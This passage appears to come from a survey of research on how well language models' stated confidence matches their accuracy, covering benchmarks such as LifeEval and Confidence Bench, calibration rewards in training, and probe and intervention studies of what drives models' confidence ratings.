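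Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true figure was 92.0%.

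Models trained to reason at length before answering did far better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150. However, the right confidence here follows from population statistics, so a good score shows that a model can work out a probability, not that it can recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

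The study also compared stated confidence with output probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two measures had similar ECE, and stated confidence was often slightly better. But the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once that reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the model will almost certainly answer C, however doubtful the reasoning was. The probability of the final letter after written reasoning is therefore a poor measure of confidence, and doing better than it is only weak evidence that stated confidence is well calibrated.

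ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could train on them. There were 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a specific word from a well-known book, and facts that a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

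The last column of the table gives the Brier score that each would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time.

| Model or person | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
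| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Twelve of the 15 models did better than they would have by always stating the same confidence, so their stated confidence carried information about which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, would have done much better by repeating one number, so newer models are not always better. Within Anthropic's Opus line, though, the Brier score improved from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6.

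Some of this success may come from recognizing the type of question. The volunteer was right on 92% of the spatial questions but only 28% of the unknowable ones. Stating the volunteer's average accuracy for each category would have given a Brier score of 0.157, achieving about half of the improvement from 0.208 to 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues do not measure how much of the models' success comes from recognizing the question type. Asking still works for the best models, but neither of the 2026 studies included base models, so they cannot show whether post-training created this ability.

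### Rewarding calibration

Developers can also reward calibration during post-training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write an answer and a confidence q. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the answer's Brier score. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the best q is the answer's true probability of being right, p. This earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the likeliest answer. The training questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and some of the necessary paragraphs were removed for two thirds of the questions. ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only correctness, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50, so confidence also separated right answers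 from wrong ones better, which rescaling alone would not achieve. On six other datasets, ECE was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 from ordinary training but still high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same reward on the newer Qwen3-8B. Its confidence stayed bunched at a few high values, apparently because it rarely produced low ones during training and so was seldom rewarded for them. Fine-tuning the model on a wide spread of confidence values beforehand lowered its average ECE on maths from 0.14 to 0.09.

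## The case that stated confidence does not report what a model knows

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy without reporting any confidence the model has. For example, the model may have only learned to write its average accuracy on a subject beside every answer. Keeling and Street (2024) examine this doubt philosophically in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They conclude that researchers mean it literally when they ascribe credences, or degrees of belief, to models, that models may have credences, and that current methods might not detect them.

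### A useful number and a measured belief

Keeling and Street give two reasons to take researchers literally when they describe a model's confidence. First, papers on calibration present that confidence as a fact and support it with measurements, which makes sense only if there is something to measure. Second, the obvious non-literal readings fail. For example, researchers are not using "confidence" as shorthand for next-token probabilities, because they also ascribe confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

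On the other non-literal reading, researchers only want a usable number. A developer who wants to warn users about doubtful answers needs a signal that matches accuracy, whether or not it reflects a belief. On this view, researchers elicit probabilities from a model without measuring its confidence. Keeling and Street reply that this does not fit the reasons researchers give. Kadavath and colleagues wanted honest systems, which have to evaluate their own confidence faithfully. Lin and colleagues warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person instead of reporting its own state, and that warning would be pointless if calibration were the only aim.

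The reply explains what researchers intend, but a user deciding whether to pay for a human check needs only a number with good calibration and discrimination. Whether that number reports the model's own uncertainty starts to matter when the questions change. A number that a model has learned to attach to one type of question may be badly wrong on another, while a report of the model's own uncertainty is more likely to stay accurate.

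Whether models have credences at all is harder to settle. Keeling and Street define a credence as an internal state that helps to cause behaviour and is of the same kind as human confidence, though physically different. They set aside what models write about themselves, because training on human text would lead a model to talk about its confidence whether or not it had any. A more promising argument is that credences best explain some abilities, such as navigating an environment described in text and then describing its layout, but learned patterns in language might explain these abilities too. Researchers can also use a model's hidden states to predict, better than chance, whether a statement it is processing is true. Keeling and Street answer that desires that happened to correlate with the truth would allow the same predictions, and that even a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

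If models do have credences, the usual methods may still fail to measure them. A model normally draws its stated confidence at random from several possible outputs, so a single number may not match its credence. Many draws give a better estimate, but their spread depends on the temperature and on whether the software excludes unlikely tokens, both of which the user sets. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and excluding no tokens. They argue that no one has yet explained why the frequency of an answer should track a credence.

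Keeling and Street add that the mismatch between strings and claims affects output probabilities even on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and puts 70% on "Yes", 10% on "No", 12% on "Probably" and the rest on irrelevant words. Reading only "Yes" gives a credence of 70%. Dividing that 70% by the total for "Yes" and "No" gives 87.5%. Both methods ignore "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Rewording the question can change all of these figures.

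The argument from randomness is the weakest of these, because a noisy measurement is still a measurement. The missing mechanism is a more serious gap, which experiments can help fill by showing what produces the stated number and what else depends on the same source.

### Confidence and the choice to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence mainly reflects whether an answer is correct. Each model first answered a question. In a separate step, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right, choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later it saw the question and answer again and chose whether to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which would show "I don't know" instead. The earlier steps did not mention this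 choice.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B did this without written reasoning. The test used 2,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran converted to multiple choice, and 500 science and maths questions with ten options each from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Kumaran calculated the usual AUROC for correctness and another for the model's choice, which shows how well a measure of confidence separates answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. The table covers the eight combinations of model and question set, and answer probability is temperature-scaled. The last two columns give results for what remains of each measure after subtracting what a linear formula can predict from the other.

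| Measure | AUROC for correctness (range) | AUROC for choice minus AUROC for correctness (median) | Remainder: AUROC for correctness (median) | Remainder: AUROC for choice (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Answer probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, while answer probability predicted both about equally well. The same held for four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on) on four sets of questions, where stated confidence predicted the choice better than correctness in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16. It still predicted correctness better than chance, as in the other accuracy tests of 2026.

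The difference between the two AUROCs is weak evidence by itself. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict almost perfectly whether it abstains, but will predict correctness only as well as the model can judge its own answers. Kumaran therefore relies on what was left of stated confidence after removing the part it shared with answer probability. This remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as a readout of the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

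A simpler account could also explain these remainders. Suppose a model overestimates its chance of being right on some question, and this misjudgment determines both its rating and its later choice. The error would show up in the remainder and predict the choice but not correctness, even though the model was judging correctness. People who are wrongly sure of an answer also report high confidence and stand by it. Kumaran grants that stated confidence is still a form of confidence, since a subjective estimate of correctness does not have to be accurate.

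The test also works only if answer probability predicts correctness well. It often did not for the reasoning models. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

### What a probe finds

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue instead that models have good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B on maths, exam questions, trivia and common misconceptions.

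Their main tool is a linear probe, which predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of h, the several thousand numbers in the hidden state at one layer of a model,

prediction = w · h + b,

with weights w that fit a set of examples where the quantity is known. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the prediction rises as the state moves that way. To compare two probes, one takes the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

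Miao and Ungar used one probe to predict a model's accuracy, measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right, and another to predict the confidence the model stated. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that poorly calibrated stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

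The accuracy probe is weak evidence for the part of that claim about knowledge. Miao and Ungar fitted it to results they had marked right or wrong, so it could use any feature of the hidden state that correlates with accuracy. They also read the hidden state before the model began its answer, which makes the probe much like P(IK). The probe could succeed by recognizing hard questions or by tracking output consistency, as Yax and colleagues found their trained predictors did on unfamiliar topics.

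Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that decoding information from a model shows that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a clear case of this in Gemma 3 27B. They could decode whether the model's answer was correct at positions in the text where altering the hidden state had no effect on stated confidence.

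The near-zero cosine is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. Orthogonal probes can even make identical predictions. If two numbers in the hidden state are always equal, one probe can read the first and another the second, and their cosine will be 0. Miao and Ungar checked for this kind of overlap by removing the ten directions most useful for predicting stated confidence. The accuracy probe still explained 72% to 96% as much variation as before, so most of its information lay outside those directions. But the two sets of directions did overlap somewhat, with correlations of up to 0.40 between their most closely related combinations.

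The two probes also came from different tasks. For the accuracy probe, the model only had to answer the question, and for the confidence probe, it only had to rate its confidence. Miao and Ungar also calculated the directions from differences between average hidden states. The cosine then reached 0.26 when the model was asked only for a rating, and −0.63 when it was asked for a rating and a solution together. So no single cosine describes how a model's accuracy and stated confidence are related.

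Miao and Ungar's interventions do show that the confidence direction affects the stated number. Pushing Llama's hidden states along it raised average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 18%. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to push on each question. ECE on maths fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. But the probe supplies the estimate, and the intervention makes the model state it. In Keeling and Street's terms, this elicits a useful number without showing that the model already believed it.

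### Unused knowledge or readiness to commit

If Miao and Ungar are right, a model has an internal estimate of its own accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. Improving the link between the two should then be enough to improve stated confidence. If the model uses the estimate for anything else, changing the hidden state along the accuracy direction should alter its behaviour, such as how often it abstains. If Kumaran is right, stated confidence does reflect an internal state, but that state is something other than an estimate of accuracy. Stated confidence should then predict the model's choices better than it predicts whether the model is correct, and changing that internal state should change the choices as well as the stated confidence.

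Experiments inside the Gemma models fit Kumaran's account better. Kumaran and colleagues found that an internal state determines much of the confidence Gemma 3 27B states. This state forms just after the answer, before the model has processed the request for a rating. When they replaced it with the state from a low-confidence answer to another question, stated confidence fell, even though the original question and answer stayed the same. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state after the answer explained 38%. They interpreted this state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

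In a later paper, Kumaran interprets the same state as readiness to commit. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the state just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Before the model answered, at the end of the question, the AUROC for the choice was 0.68. Much of the signal therefore appeared only with the answer. Kumaran also isolated a direction linked to stated confidence but not to answer probability. Pushing the hidden state along this direction towards low confidence made the model abstain more often.

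A direction specific to answer probability also affected abstention, so abstention does not depend only on readiness to commit. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise reports that stated confidence and answer probability each improved predictions of abstention in all four models tested.

These results are evidence against the idea that stated confidence merely imitates the way people talk, at least in the Gemma models, because the number a model gives depends on a state that also affects its behavior. They do not refute Miao and Ungar, because a model's stated confidence could reflect its readiness to commit to an answer without using the information it has about accuracy.

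Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Yet neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, models kept answering almost everything. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged only 67% at penalties of 10 or more.

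If stated confidence estimates correctness, it should stay stable when the penalty for an error changes, since the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. Stable confidence could also reflect a willingness to answer regardless of the stakes, because abstention hardly changed either. The experiment is evidence against the view that confidence reflects a willingness to answer that takes the consequences of an error into account. In Kumaran's experiments, models abstained more often when the prompt included the warning "better to be safe than sorry", so a prompt's wording can affect whether a model answers even if a numerical penalty does not.

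### How the comparison depends on measurement

Kumaran's argument, like Tian and colleagues' case for asking models how confident they are, compares stated confidence with output probability. Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that such comparisons can depend on how researchers measure the probability. They tested five open-weight assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations in all. They held fixed each answer, its stated confidence and its grade as right or wrong, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its probability. This text was either the bare question or the original prompt, which had asked for both an answer and a confidence. To avoid penalizing long answers, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

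| Measure | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

For the same answers, whether stated confidence discriminates better than answer probability depends on whether answer probability is measured after the bare question or after the original prompt. The average ECE for answer probability is almost identical in the two cases, but it changes greatly in individual combinations. Answer probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question, where it was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was always too high. The gap in ECE between stated confidence and answer probability shifted by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its average size of 0.304 after the bare question. For discrimination and ECE alike, the better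 measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

Most of this shift came from the instruction. When the prompt asked only for a short guess and didn't mention confidence, stated confidence went from leading answer probability by 0.153 in AUROC to trailing it by 0.019. How the token probabilities were combined mattered less. Using only the first token's probability changed the gap in ECE by 0.05 to 0.06.

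The comparison also depends on whose answer the researchers score. Under the original prompt, measuring the probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer changed the gap in ECE by 0.224. In a separate test, Kim and Kang had models rate answers from other sources without telling them who wrote each one. The models' stated confidence in the reference answer was only 5.6 percentage points higher than in another model's wrong answer, and in 22% of pairs it was lower. Models gave their own wrong answers about as much confidence as the reference answers.

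On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the form used in the reference answer raised stated confidence by 11.4 points. Both forms make the same claim, so this increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that stated confidence reports the model's belief in that claim.

Kumaran's main comparison is less vulnerable to the context problem, because it used multiple-choice questions and measured the probabilities under the same prompt that produced the answers. When Kim and Kang repeated their test in a multiple-choice format, the gap in AUROC shifted by only 0.043 on average, and the change never affected which measure scored higher.
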